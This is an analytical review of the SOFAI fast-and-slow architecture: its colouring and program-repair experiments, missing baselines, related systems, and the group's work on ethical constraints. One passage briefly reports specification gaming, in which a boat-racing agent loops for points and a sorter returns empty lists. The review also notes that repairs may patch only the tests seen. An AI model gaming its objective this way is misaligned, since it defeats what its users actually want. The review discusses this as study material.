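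The feedback in this example therefore reveals part of a possible solution. The smaller problem consists of the vertices involved in conflicts, so it could cover much of the graph after a very bad first attempt. The paper does not report how large these solved examples were in the 25-vertex runs.

The second task is program repair. DebugBench contains 4,253 programs in Python, Java and C++, each with a bug that the dataset's creators inserted into working code. Khandelwal and colleagues used the Python and C++ programs. They submitted each repair to LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, which runs it on hidden tests. A repair counts as correct if it passes all of them.

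One exercise asks for the kth factor of a number n. The buggy program stops after finding k factors but returns a result only if it has found k + 1, so it always returns −1. The model's first repair still fails when n is 4 and k is 3. The module sends the model that input, the expected output (4) and the program's output (−1). The second repair passes every test.

### The results

These are the success rates, in percent, with Granite as the fast solver and DeepSeek R1 8B as the slow one:

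| Task | SOFAI-LM | DeepSeek R1 8B alone |
|---|---|---|
| Colouring, 25 vertices | 42 | 2 |
| Python repair | 70 | 37 |
| C++ repair | 73 | 40 |

Khandelwal and colleagues also tested the retry loop without the fallback, and it solved more problems than the reasoning model alone in every pairing of models. Most of the improvement came within the first five attempts, though success was highest with 15. Rossi told Brodsky that "looping once or twice is often enough to reach high-quality answers". The experiment didn't test so few attempts, and 15 were not enough for most of the 25-vertex graphs.

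The evidence for a gain in speed is much weaker than the evidence for a gain in accuracy. The paper describes DeepSeek as faster on average than the loop, but the next sentence says that the loop uses much less time. In the supplement, Qwen is faster than the loop at every graph size, yet the full system, which runs the same loop first, is faster than Qwen on larger graphs.

The format of the feedback affected performance on graph colouring. The researchers compared feedback that listed one error per line with feedback that put the same content on a single line. They also compared two kinds of episodic memory. Minimal memory stores past problems with their correct solutions, and extended memory adds the failed attempts and the feedback on them. The list with minimal memory worked best, solving 42% of the 25-vertex graphs in an average of 27 seconds. The list also did better on smaller graphs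 and with Llama, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Oddly, the researchers cite this analysis as their reason for using single-line feedback in program repair.

### How much the reasoning model contributes

The paper reports 42% for both the best version of the feedback loop and the full system with the reasoning model. This suggests that the reasoning model adds almost nothing on 25-vertex graphs. But the caption for the feedback comparison also mentions DeepSeek R1, so those runs may have included the reasoning model too.

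Even if they did, DeepSeek solved only 2 of the 100 graphs when working alone, which limits what it can have contributed to the system. In the best version of the system, it receives only the original problem, as it does when working alone. The researchers set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to 0, so the same prompt should produce the same answer. If both tests used the same graphs and prompt, DeepSeek can have added at most 2 of the 42 graphs the system solved, and the retry loop must have solved at least 40.

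The reported time saving is hard to reconcile with a working fallback. The system failed on 58 graphs, so the module must have called DeepSeek on at least those. It could have avoided at most 42% of the calls, and it also had to run the loop. Khandelwal and colleagues nevertheless report a "much lower time" than for DeepSeek alone. Either DeepSeek was unusually quick on the graphs that the loop couldn't solve, or the reported time leaves out the fallback.

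In program repair, the slow solver did contribute. Success depended on what information the module passed to it, so it must have repaired some programs that the fast model could not. The text gives no success rate for the loop alone on this task, so how much the slow solver contributed is unclear.

### Why failed attempts helped in one task and not the other

The researchers tried three prompts for the reasoning model: the problem alone, the problem with one of the fast model's attempts, and the problem with the full history of attempts and feedback. In program repair, more information led to more successes, usually at the cost of more time. In colouring, the problem alone worked best. (The paper calls the single attempt the "best" one, but for program repair the pseudocode selects the last.)

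Khandelwal and colleagues offer an explanation that they call a conjecture. A bug in DebugBench affects one part of a program, so a failed repair may need only a small change and is a useful starting point. A wrong colouring may need changes throughout the graph, in which case the failed attempt could bias the reasoning model toward a solution that should be discarded.

The conjecture is plausible, but the fast model's results in colouring don't easily fit it. The loop gives the fast model its own failed attempts, yet the model solves far more graphs with the loop than without it. If failed colourings are harmful, something else in the loop must outweigh the harm. The most likely candidates are the additional attempts and the solved examples.

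The two tasks also differ in how much the feedback reveals. A model could work out the list of conflicting edges from the graph and its own answer. A failed hidden test shows an input and the correct output, which may be new information about what the program should do. This could explain why the full history helped most in repair. It doesn't explain why a failed program on its own also helped. The researchers' conjecture fits that result better. They could separate the two explanations by giving the reasoning model the full history with the test results removed.

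The evidence of harm on 25-vertex graphs is also weak. The fast model's part of the run is the same under all three prompts, so if DeepSeek solves at most two additional graphs with the best prompt, it can solve at most two fewer with the others. The supplement reports the same pattern on smaller graphs and with other pairs of models, and most of the evidence of harm comes from those runs.

### A checker for only one side

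In the comparison behind the paper's title, the fast model gets up to 15 attempts, a program that recognizes a correct answer, and a description of its errors, while the reasoning model on its own gets one attempt and no feedback. SOFAI-LM's higher score could therefore come from the architecture, the checker, or the extra attempts.

An earlier experiment shows how much a checker and more attempts can do by themselves. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 100 small graphs to colour:

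| Method | Solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 16% |
| GPT-4 checks and criticizes its own answers | 2% |
| Program checks; GPT-4 learns only that the answer was wrong | 38% |
| Program checks; GPT-4 learns the first error | 37% |
| Program checks; GPT-4 learns every error | 34% |
| Up to 15 attempts with the same prompt and no feedback; program accepts any correct answer | 40% |

GPT-4 did as well with no feedback as with a full list of errors. The gain came from several attempts and a program that could recognize a correct one. The results still support SOFAI's decision to put the checking outside the language model, because GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings when it judged them itself.

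The checker is part of SOFAI-LM's architecture, so including it in the test is reasonable for someone choosing between SOFAI-LM and a single call to a small reasoning model. But anyone who has a checker can also use it with the reasoning model, so a more informative comparison would give DeepSeek the same 15 attempts and the same feedback. A second control would let Granite try 15 times without feedback, at a temperature above 0 so that its answers vary. Khandelwal and colleagues report neither comparison.

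The missing control matters more for program repair than for colouring. To match SOFAI-LM in repair, DeepSeek would need to raise its success rate 1.9-fold in Python and 1.8-fold in C++. GPT-4's success rate rose 2.5-fold in Stechly and colleagues' test, so equal access to the checker might well be enough for DeepSeek to match SOFAI-LM. In colouring 25-vertex graphs, DeepSeek would need a 21-fold increase, which extra attempts alone seem unlikely to achieve.

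But DeepSeek's 2% may understate what even this small model can do. *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (Heyman and Zylberberg, 2025) points out that DeepSeek recommends a temperature of at least 0.5 for R1. Khandelwal and colleagues used 0 for every model. Length limits can also cut off a reasoning model before it answers. Even on graphs with only 8 vertices, Heyman and Zylberberg had to rerun 421 of 6,600 responses from Claude 3.7 Sonnet because they exceeded a 9,000-token limit. Khandelwal and colleagues don't report their limit.

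Another weakness of the repair scores is that the same tests provide the feedback and decide whether a repair is correct. The fast model probably can't pass by memorizing answers, because there are many hidden tests and each round reveals only one failure, but it can patch the cases it has seen without finding the underlying bug. Researchers on program repair therefore often distinguish "plausible" repairs, which pass the tests, from correct ones, and SOFAI-LM's 70% and 73% are rates of plausible repairs.

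### Stronger models on graph colouring

Larger reasoning models were already much better at colouring small graphs in 2025. Heyman and Zylberberg tested several on 500 problems with 8 vertices and four colours, asking each problem five times in each of two wordings. At their highest reasoning settings, OpenAI's o3-mini made 2 errors in 5,000 answers and xAI's Grok 3 Mini made 5, so a retry loop would have almost nothing to correct.

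Most models' errors were false claims that a graph had no valid colouring, and many followed from invented edges. With the standard mathematical wording, the full DeepSeek R1 made 39 such claims, and in 33 of them it had invented edges that would have made the claim true. The module can't check a reply of "not solvable", so the retry loop would help with these errors only if the module treated every such reply as a failure. That is safe only when the graphs are known to be solvable.

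Reasoning models become less accurate as problems get larger. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine kinds of puzzle, including graph colouring. Accuracy was high on easy versions but often dropped abruptly beyond some level of difficulty, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. The 25-vertex graphs were probably beyond that level for DeepSeek R1 8B. A stronger model could handle larger graphs before its accuracy dropped, so with such a model, the advantage that SOFAI-LM shows at 25 vertices might appear only on larger graphs, if at all.

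Model size makes a large difference in this range. *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (2026) reports results on various graph problems with 31 to 50 vertices, where a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters averaged 0.06 out of 1 and GPT-OSS-120B averaged 0.74. The small model's score rose to 0.32 when it needed only one success among several attempts, so small reasoning models also benefit from the repeated attempts that DeepSeek didn't get.

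With repeated attempts, a small model can outperform a much larger one. *Infeasibility Aware Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports a test of colouring graphs with as few colours as possible. GPT-5.2 produced valid colourings in 22.2% of cases. A specially trained 8-billion-parameter Llama model did so in 10.1% of cases with one attempt and 24.1% with the best of eight. This resembles SOFAI-LM's result but required neither feedback nor a slow solver.

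*MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on unequal access. It tested twelve models on 329 problems of 39 types, including colouring with a fixed number of colours. At least one leading model had failed each problem. Each model worked once without tools and once with a Python environment that included conventional constraint solvers. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, with extended thinking off, solved 18.5% without tools and 70.5% with them. GPT-5.5 solved 66.9% without tools.

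With the same tools as Claude, GPT-5.5 solved 80.9% and was ahead again. Comparing Claude with tools to GPT-5.5 without them would have supported a title much like the SOFAI-LM paper's. The tools were more powerful than SOFAI-LM's error messages, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over, but the reversal shows why both models in a comparison need the same help.

A checker can still help with hard constraint problems. In *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.4% of problems from a class with no known fast general method, compared with 94.4% of closely matched easier ones. All but the three strongest of the twelve models struggled to colour the edges of a graph, a task related to SOFAI's.

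### Stronger models on program repair

Recent program repair results come from benchmarks other than DebugBench, so they don't directly show how a current reasoning model would compare with SOFAI-LM's 70% and 73%. The closest match is QuixBugs, a set of 40 short programs with one bug each. *DebugRepair* (Wu et al., 2026) describes a system that debugs programs with a language model and correctly repairs all 40 in both Java and Python, equalling the best earlier systems. The paper also reports 224 correct repairs on Defects4J, a collection of bugs from real Java projects, 59 more than the best competing system.

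Strong models now differ little on some widely used repair tests. *DDBench* (2026) compares six models whose scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, are within 7 percentage points of one another. But they solved between 9.7% and 51.6% of bugs in distributed systems, where several programs run at once and the order of events can vary. A retry loop has more room to improve results on such bugs than on short exercises, but the repairs are also harder to check. A faulty repair may pass a test on one run and fail it on the next, so a module that accepts the first passing answer would sometimes accept a program that still has the bug.

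## What the four experiments share and whether the architecture explains their results

All four systems run the fast solver first and start the slow solver only if the module finds the fast answer inadequate, but they have little else in common.

| | Grid | Planning | Graph colouring | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast solver | Picks the best move on record | Retrieves a stored plan, or Plansformer writes one | Mistral-7B | Granite 3.3 8B without thinking, or Llama 3.1 |
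| Slow solver | MDFT, a model of human choice | Fast Downward, LPG or EFP 2.0 | DSATUR with backtracking | A small reasoning model |
| What starts the slow solver | A poor trip so far or low trust, if the expected gain also outweighs the cost | A plan that reaches too few goals; in 2023, also low confidence | Five rounds without improvement, or a score that stays too low | 15 failed attempts, or no further improvement |
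| Who supplies the standard of correctness | Nobody, for a proposed move; the module estimates its reward from past trips | The author of the problem, who states the goals | The graph itself, for colourings; nobody, for "not solvable" | The graph itself, or LeetCode's hidden tests |
| When time runs out | The module returns the fast move | The module returns the fast plan if it is good enough, otherwise nothing | The run counts as a failure after 200 seconds | No time limit reported |
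| Reflection and learning | Both | No reflection; the retrieval solver gains experience, but Plansformer doesn't | No reflection; a memory of past graphs | No reflection; a memory of past problems |

### Estimating quality and checking it

In the grid, the module has only indirect evidence of whether a move is good, because its outcome is not yet known. In the other three systems, a program can test the answer directly.

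The module has much less to judge when a checker can test the answers. The 2025 planning system doesn't use confidence, and the rules for the colouring and language-model systems don't use confidence, risk aversion or an estimate of the slow solver's running time. These experiments mainly test whether a checker, repeated attempts and a fallback are useful. Recognizing a doubtful answer is harder when a program can't check it, and almost all the evidence that SOFAI can do this comes from the grid experiment.

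The grid is also the only task on which the developers tested all the metacognitive functions. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* reports arbitration, reflection and learning for the grid, but only arbitration for planning. The article also claims benefits in scheduling and "open-ended exploratory domains", but describes no experiments in either.

One planning result suggests that arbitration and learning can work against each other. On the epistemic problems, the version that used both retrieval measures solved fewer problems than the versions that used only one. It used a retrieved plan 115 times, compared with 86 and 74 for the others. Fabiano and colleagues explain that each retrieved plan replaces a new solution from the slow solver, so the system gains less experience to reuse later. If they are right, a module that considers only the current problem will accept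 too many fast answers early.

### Is SOFAI a familiar method under a psychological name?

Computer scientists already had several ways to divide work between programs. In algorithm selection, a program uses the features of a problem to pick one solver from a portfolio, usually before any solver runs. A model cascade starts with a model that uses little compute and passes the problem to one that uses more if the first answer seems unreliable. Plan-SOFAI closely resembles a third method, generate-and-check. A sceptic can object that SOFAI's module does no more than these methods, and that calling it "metacognition" doesn't help explain the results.

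The objection is convincing for the systems with a checker. If the checker is reliable and there is enough time, a cascade solves every problem that either solver can solve, so it beats both whenever they fail on different problems. In the 2025 Blocksworld test, Plansformer solved 68% of the problems and Fast Downward 51%. If their failures were independent, at least one of them would solve 84% of the problems (1 − 0.32 × 0.49). SOFAI solved 83%, about what we would expect from a plain cascade. The module's time estimate is an addition to a plain cascade, and it seems to have avoided many hopeless searches in Briefcaseworld.

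SOFAI's developers have replied to the comparison with algorithm selection several times, but only briefly. The 2021 paper on metacognition attributes the difference to the nature of the two kinds of solver and how the module controls them, and Ganapini and colleagues repeated this in 2022. In 2023, Fabiano and colleagues called the module "structurally and conceptually different" from portfolio selection without explaining how.

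Parts of a fuller reply are scattered through the papers. The module uses the fast answer and the confidence attached to it to choose whether to deliberate, and it learns from its decisions and reflects on them. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues contrast this with two other fast-and-slow systems, MRPC and EXIT, whose arbitration they describe as "either hard-coded or lacks adaptive self-monitoring".

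SOFAI differs from algorithm selection in using the fast answer, but a cascade also checks the fast answer before deciding whether to run a slower solver. Learning which solver works best is also common in algorithm selection. Reflection is more unusual, but in the grid it always took extra time and didn't always improve the reward.

Much of SOFAI's own arbitration is also hard-coded. The averages in the grid rule change with experience, but the rule and its tolerance of 0.95 are fixed. SOFAI-LM always allows up to 15 attempts. Khandelwal and colleagues leave for future work a module that learns when to retry and which solver to call. Ganapini and colleagues acknowledge that their rule somewhat resembles established reinforcement learning techniques, including UCB, which favors options that a program has seldom tried.

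SOFAI's most distinctive feature may be the shared record that lets the fast solver in the grid experiment learn from the slow solver's moves. An ordinary cascade doesn't necessarily improve its faster model this way. But this benefit only requires storing the slow solver's moves, so a much simpler rule could decide when to call that solver.

### The missing comparison

To test whether the module's rule explains the results, the developers would need to run the same solvers and shared record with a simple fixed rule instead. The grid and planning papers don't include this test. They compare SOFAI with each solver alone, and vary the quality of the fast solver or the settings of the module's rule.

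One control for the grid would call the slow solver on a random 34% of moves, the share it made at maximum risk aversion. If the reward stayed about the same, the module's choice of when to call it would have no value. Another control would use the slow solver for the first 100 trips and the fast one afterward, which would show how much of the skill learning requires a module. Both would be quick to run, since the slow solver averaged 236 milliseconds per trip. Even 5,000 trips that used it for every move would take about 20 minutes, not counting its initial training.

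The colouring experiment comes closest to the missing comparison. Khandelwal and colleagues included the original version of SOFAI, which is essentially a cascade with a fixed rule. It gave the language model one attempt, checked the answer and called DSATUR if the check failed. On solvable graphs, the original version's success rate equalled DSATUR's at every size and nearly matched SOFAI-v2's. SOFAI-v2's larger lead on unsolvable graphs depends on unproved replies.

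Khandelwal and colleagues also timed the systems without the 200-second limit. On solvable graphs with 20 vertices, SOFAI-v2 took 65 seconds on average, the fixed rule 87 and DSATUR alone 82. The retry loop may save time, but it is unclear how it could bring the average a fifth below DSATUR's, because in the main test the language model can't have coloured more than about 7% of graphs this size.

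### Other systems that make the same choice

*SwiftSage* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent for simulated science tasks, such as finding out whether an unknown object conducts electricity. Its fast module, Swift, is a small model that learned by imitation, and its slow module, Sage, uses a large language model to plan. According to *System Switch* (Bailo, 2026), fixed triggers such as a lack of reward or an invalid action start the slow module. SOFAI's developers cite this separate rule as a precedent for keeping metacognition outside the solvers. The SOFAI-LM paper lists SwiftSage among the applications of the original SOFAI architecture, although a different group built it. A fixed rule like SwiftSage's would be a good baseline for SOFAI.

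Bailo also describes ReDAct, a 2026 system in which a small language model passes a decision to a larger one when its uncertainty exceeds a calibrated threshold. ReDAct matched the larger model in two simulated environments while passing on only about 15% of the decisions. CogniWeb, a web agent from 2025, switches when it gets stuck or reaches an invalid state.

Bailo's own experiment, from October 2026, uses the video game Doom. The fast solvers are models that answer multiple-choice questions in a single pass and give each option a probability. The slow solver is Qwen3.6, a reasoning model with 35 billion parameters. In the first part, the models answered 600 questions about which command to give next, and a rule-based program defined the correct answers. Bailo gave the reasoning model the 30% of questions on which the fast model was least confident, and compared this with giving it a random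 30%.

The results depended on how well a model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Fast model | AUROC | Correct alone | Correct with 30% passed on | Difference from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
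| Laya, base | 0.89 | 56% | 75% | +15 points |
| Laya, typed-decisions | 0.77 | 59% | 67% | +5 points |
| Kev 9B | 0.61 | 60% | 62% | −1 point |
| Strands Decider | 0.60 | 59% | 60% | −2 points |

The reasoning model alone got 69% right, so the base version of Laya did about as well with less than a third of the calls. Kev 9B was the most accurate fast model on its own, but its confidence didn't help decide what to pass on to the reasoning model. The advantage over random choice shrank to 13 points when Bailo picked the fast model and the rate on one set of games and tested them on another, and to 8 points when the answer options were also shuffled.

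Even Laya's confidence mostly reflected the type of situation. The model was right in 98% of the fights and never right when the correct command was to leave through the exit. Within each type, its confidence picked out errors no better than chance. A fixed rule that passed on certain types of situation might have worked nearly as well, if the program could recognize those types in advance.

The SOFAI papers don't report AUROC or a similar measure for any of their fast solvers. Such a measure would be especially informative for the grid, where the only published formula for confidence doesn't account for whether a move's results are good.

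In the second part, the fast model played Doom in real time. The reasoning model took over when the fast model was repeatedly unsure, or when the player got stuck, failed to carry out commands, kept repeating the same command or found nothing new. As a control, Bailo kept these triggers but replaced the reasoning model's plan with a fixed command to explore. With the main fast model, the reasoning version and the control both covered 83 map cells per game on average. The control opened more doors (9.7 against 8.0) but died twice as often (2.7 times per game against 1.3). The player didn't reach the exit in any of the 33 games. Bailo ran only three games with each version, so the difference in deaths could be due to chance.

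This control measures how much the reasoning model's advice helps once the system has asked for it, while the random 30% in the first part tests whether the system asks at the right moments. SOFAI would benefit from both tests. The Doom games also kept running while the reasoning model worked, which created a problem that SOFAI's experiments avoid. With the more elaborate prompts, the model's plans were typically based on a view of the game that was 9 to 29 seconds old. In SOFAI's experiments, the grids, plans and graphs stay the same while the slow solver works, and only the remaining time changes.

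### A separate module or built-in control

Many people now use AI systems that choose between fast and slow answers without a module like SOFAI's. In late 2025, companies such as OpenAI automated the choice of model for each prompt, as Nick Byrd explains in *Strategic Reflectivism*, an episode of the podcast *Upon Reflection*. In other designs, a single model adjusts how much it reasons. Bailo lists Pangu Embedded, from 2025, among the systems that select or adapt their reasoning depth.

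A separate module with a written rule makes the switching decision easier to inspect. A log can show the fast solver's confidence, the threshold it missed and the estimated cost of deliberating. An engineer can then change the risk aversion and see whether the decision changes. Because SOFAI's developers published their rule, readers can also find mistakes in it, such as the formulas that go wrong when rewards are negative. If a model sets its own effort, the choice depends on what it learned in training, and there may be no explicit threshold to read. Investigators have to infer the pattern by comparing how long the model reasons about different problems. An automatic router between models could have a readable rule, but users can examine it only if the company publishes it.

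A log of the switch doesn't explain why a solver gave a particular answer. A model's written reasoning can be more useful for this, whichever arrangement started it. In Bailo's games, closed doors stopped the reasoning model's plans 25 times in the three main versions. In 17 of these cases, its written reasoning included the conclusion that the door needed a key, although the doors were ordinary. A record of triggers and confidence values would not have revealed this mistake. Written reasoning can also be misleading, and Bailo did not systematically test whether it matched the state of the game. SOFAI-LM could provide both kinds of evidence because it combines an external module with a reasoning model.

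### Does SOFAI depend on dual-process theory?

SOFAI can work whether or not System 1 and System 2 are real units, which psychologists dispute. A program can save time by looking up an old answer before it starts a search, even if people don't think that way. In the colouring paper, Khandelwal and colleagues also draw on an older theory by Norman and Shallice, in which a supervisory process steps in when routine behaviour isn't enough, but the program would run the same way under either description.

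The developers' claims about human-like behaviour do depend on psychology. The developers compare the grid system's changes over time with human skill learning, and its response to risk aversion with human cognitive control, but they haven't tested either comparison on human participants. Khandelwal and colleagues plan experiments on SOFAI-v2 that would vary the pressure to be fast or accurate, or interfere with its memory, to see whether it responds as people do in classic studies.

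## How SOFAI's authors have treated ethical constraints

None of the SOFAI experiments described so far requires the system to make a moral decision, but the project has roots in research on ethics. Booch and colleagues launched it with a 2020 article that cites several of the group's papers on ethical AI. Rossi co-wrote most of the group's work on the subject. That work studies people or other programs, not SOFAI's metacognitive module.

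### The position papers of 2019

"Preferences and ethical priorities: thinking fast and slow in AI", a two-page 2019 conference paper by Rossi and Andrea Loreggia, predates the first SOFAI system by more than two years. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) cites it as a call to extend formal models of preference, which could not represent the context of a decision.

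In *Building Ethically Bounded AI* (2018, conference version 2019), Rossi and Mattei argue that ethical principles should limit how freely an AI system can pursue its goal. They give examples of programs that achieved a goal in a way nobody wanted. One, in a boat-racing game, went in circles hitting the same targets for points instead of racing. Another had to sort lists and always returned an empty one, which counts as sorted. Rossi and Mattei describe two earlier projects they worked on, but report no new system or experiment.

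The first project uses CP-nets, which are sets of conditional preferences such as "if the car is a convertible, I prefer red". One CP-net represents the user's preferences, another represents ethical priorities, and a program measures the distance between them. If the distance is below a threshold, the system follows the user's preferences alone. Otherwise it goes down the user's ranking until it finds an acceptable compromise, as defined by a second threshold.

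The first threshold applies to the two sets of preferences as a whole, not to the decision at hand. Suppose a driver's preferences match the ethical priorities except that the driver likes to speed past schools. The system could treat the driver's preferences as close enough and follow them, unless the distance measure gives that difference a lot of weight.

The second project is a film recommender. A parent gives examples of films that the children may and may not watch, and the system learns an ethical policy from these examples. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The system also learns a policy that aims for high ratings, and the designer sets how far the ethical policy overrides it.

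Rossi and Mattei leave open who should decide the ethical limits, and how a system should adapt to different cultures and changes over time. They also ask whether a system made of ethically bounded parts is itself ethically bounded. The last question matters for SOFAI, which can change solvers in the middle of a task. Two solvers might each have a safe plan for finishing a task, but a system that switches between them halfway would complete neither plan.

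### Policy orchestration

The group's most detailed experiment on ethical constraints uses the video game Pac-Man. In *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (2018), Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues built a program that switches between playing for points and obeying a rule. They published the work in 2019 as *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration*.

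Pac-Man moves through a maze eating dots and avoiding ghosts. After swallowing a capsule, it can eat the ghosts for a short time, while they are "scared", and earn extra points. The researchers' constraint is that Pac-Man must not eat ghosts. They never state this rule to the program, which has to infer it from 100 recorded games.

No person played those games. The researchers trained another program with an added penalty of 1,000 points for eating a ghost, and made it move at random 3% of the time to imitate human error. They then applied inverse reinforcement learning, which works backward from behaviour to the rewards that would explain it:

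| Event | Points in the game | Learned weight × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Eating a dot | +10 | +2.84 |
| Clearing the maze | +500 | +55.07 |
| Eating a ghost | +200 | −970.59 |
| Getting caught by a ghost | −500 | −234.34 |

The method correctly found that the program that played the recorded games avoided eating ghosts, but it overestimated how strongly. The learned weights make eating a ghost about four times as bad as getting caught, when for the program it was at most twice as bad. Glazier and colleagues point out that many different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour. A system that learns ethics from examples could therefore follow a rule well in ordinary situations and still misjudge a choice between two harms.

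The researchers used the learned weights to train a constrained policy and the game's points to train a reward-seeking one. Over 100 games, the reward-seeking policy averaged 1,676 points. The constrained policy averaged 1,269 points and ate 0.03 ghosts per game. The highest possible score is about 2,170, or about 1,370 without eating ghosts.

A third component, the orchestrator, chooses one of the two policies at every step. It is a contextual bandit, a program that repeatedly chooses among a few options and learns which one pays best in which circumstances. For each policy, it draws a plausible payoff from its current beliefs, given the distance to the nearest scared ghost. It plays the policy with the higher draw, observes the result and updates its beliefs. During training, the payoff is

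λ × (constraint reward + expected future constraint reward) + (1 − λ) × (game reward + expected future game reward)

The user chooses λ, a number from 0 to 1. At 0 the orchestrator always follows the reward-seeking policy, and at 1 it always follows the constrained one.

Noothigattu and colleagues trained the orchestrator for 100 games at each value of λ and tested it on another 100. It ate many ghosts when λ was 0.215 or lower and almost none when λ was above 0.22. The learned weights roughly explain where the change happens. After the researchers scaled them to match the game's points, eating a ghost lost about 930 constraint points and earned 200 game points. These amounts cancel out when λ is about 0.18, and expected future rewards presumably account for the gap between that value and the observed threshold. Because the behavior changes so abruptly, a user who set λ to 0.2, hoping to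 give the constraint a fifth of the weight, would get a program that eats as many ghosts as it can.

At moderate values of λ, the orchestrator learned to play the constrained policy whenever a ghost was scared and the reward-seeking policy at other times. This is sensible, since Pac-Man can break the rule only while a ghost is scared. It is also easy to inspect, because a log can record which policy chose each move. The researchers kept two policies for this transparency, rather than merging the two sets of rewards and training a single policy. They don't report how a single policy would have performed.

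The task was easier than a real ethical problem because the researchers had already worked out what was morally relevant. The only information the orchestrator received about the situation was the distance to a scared ghost. The orchestrator could also add little to the score, since the constrained policy alone came within about 100 points of the highest score possible without eating ghosts.

*MORAL* (2022), which presents a later method for learning from several people's norms, criticizes policy orchestration for learning from a single expert and for relying on a trade-off, λ, that someone has to set by hand. Noothigattu and colleagues had themselves suggested learning λ from demonstrations as future work.

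Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*. They argue that there is no principled basis for calling this program's behaviour moral, because it has no separate moral reward function. The rewards behind the constrained policy mix the intended moral penalty with points for playing well. The learned weights confirm this, since eating dots and clearing the maze both have positive values. The label makes no difference to someone who only wants Pac-Man to leave the ghosts alone. But the mixing would matter if the program had to justify a move, because nobody could tell how much of the choice came from the moral penalty and how much from the points for playing well.

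The orchestrator resembles SOFAI's module in choosing between two ways of acting, but it picks a policy without first receiving a proposed move, and its choice doesn't depend on confidence or computing time. Neither policy involves more deliberation than the other. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues list the work among other approaches inspired by dual-process theory, not as a version of SOFAI.

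### From learned penalties to SOFAI's grid

Glazier and colleagues' 2021 method separates the penalties from the ordinary rewards. It starts with a grid whose ordinary rewards are known, then finds the penalties that best explain the demonstrated trips. The reward in the constrained grid is the ordinary reward minus the penalty. This partly answers Knoks and Slavkovik's objection, because the penalties have their own function. Whether that function is moral still depends on what the demonstrators were trying to avoid.

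The method learns both hard constraints, which the program must never break, and soft ones, which carry a penalty if broken. Glazier and colleagues motivate soft constraints by asking whether to break the speed limit in an emergency. A penalty can apply to a move, a cell or a feature such as colour, so what the program learns about blue cells in one grid can apply in another. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022), a companion paper, covers the same kinds of constraint.

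Glazier and colleagues then replaced the bandit with MDFT, which later became SOFAI's slow solver. They measured trip length, broken rules and total reward. Their system did not include SOFAI's module for deciding when to deliberate, and they left a metacognitive component for future work.

Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues cite a 2022 conference paper by Loreggia and colleagues, "Making human-like moral decisions", as a source for MDFT and for the grid's rewards and penalties, but not for the metacognitive module. The "moral decisions" in its title were therefore probably choices of the same kind, between moves that do or don't incur a fixed penalty.

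The grid is the closest SOFAI's experiments come to ethics, but its 50-point penalty could represent a road toll as easily as a moral violation. SOFAI also does not include learning rules by watching others follow them, which seems to be the part of the earlier work most useful for ethics. Its fast solver learns that a cell carries a penalty by entering it or from the record of an earlier trip through it. This is harmless in a simulation but would be a bad way to learn which actions injure people.

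### When people think a rule may be broken

In the group's study of actual moral judgments, Awad and colleagues asked people when it is acceptable to cut in line. They recruited 407 people online and kept the answers of 301 after an attention check. Each participant read about a line in one of three places: a deli (12 scenarios), a bathroom (7) or an airport (6). In one scenario, a customer has dropped his spoon and wants another without waiting again. In another, a traveller's flight leaves in 20 minutes.

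Participants answered yes or no to whether cutting in line was acceptable. They also rated, from −50 to +50, how it would affect the person cutting, people at the front, middle and back of the line, and everyone in line together. Finally, they answered a question about how people would fare if everyone in the same situation cut in line.

The share of participants who approved varied by degrees from one scenario to another. The researchers take this as evidence against a simple rule such as "never cut" or "cut only if you don't want what the line is for". The judgments correlated most strongly with answers to the question about everyone cutting. In the researchers' account, people use fast thinking to follow an established rule and slow thinking to decide when to make an exception, which can involve weighing the consequences or considering whether everyone could accept the exception.

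The results fit this account but don't establish it. Approval could also vary by degrees if each participant followed a simple rule and the rules differed. One might always excuse people who had already waited, while another might excuse only emergencies. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that it is still uncertain whether imagining everyone doing the same is a slow process.

The order of the study's questions bears on SOFAI's main assumption. Half the participants rated the consequences before judging whether cutting was acceptable, and the other half rated them afterward. The order made no statistically detectable difference in any of the 25 scenarios. The researchers conjecture that people had already thought through the consequences when they made their judgment. But the result would be the same if people judged quickly and further thought rarely changed their minds, in which case prompting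 them to deliberate would achieve little. The study is too small to settle the matter, with only about 50 people per scenario in each order.

Awad and colleagues extended CP-nets to represent such judgments in a machine. Their "SEP-nets" add variables for the scenario, such as the place and the reason for cutting in line, and for its evaluation, such as the effect on the last person in line. These variables determine a preference for or against allowing the person to cut. The researchers want a machine to be able to make snap judgments and also reason about the details. They call the work descriptive ethics, meaning that it concerns what people think is right. A machine that predicted these answers perfectly would match what most people in the sample accept, which may not be what it ought to do.

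### Nudging people toward fast or slow thinking

In 2023, members of the group proposed a system in which AI influences how a person thinks about a decision. A nudge steers people toward a choice without taking away the alternatives, as when a cafeteria puts fruit on the easiest shelf to reach. Ganapini, Fabiano and colleagues (2023), in *Value-based Fast and Slow AI Nudging*, call their design FASCAI, for Fast and Slow Collaborative AI. It has three kinds of nudge:

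- To encourage fast thinking, the machine shows its recommendation immediately. This relies on anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they see.
- To encourage slow thinking, the machine waits until the person has made an initial decision, then shows its recommendation so that the person compares the two.
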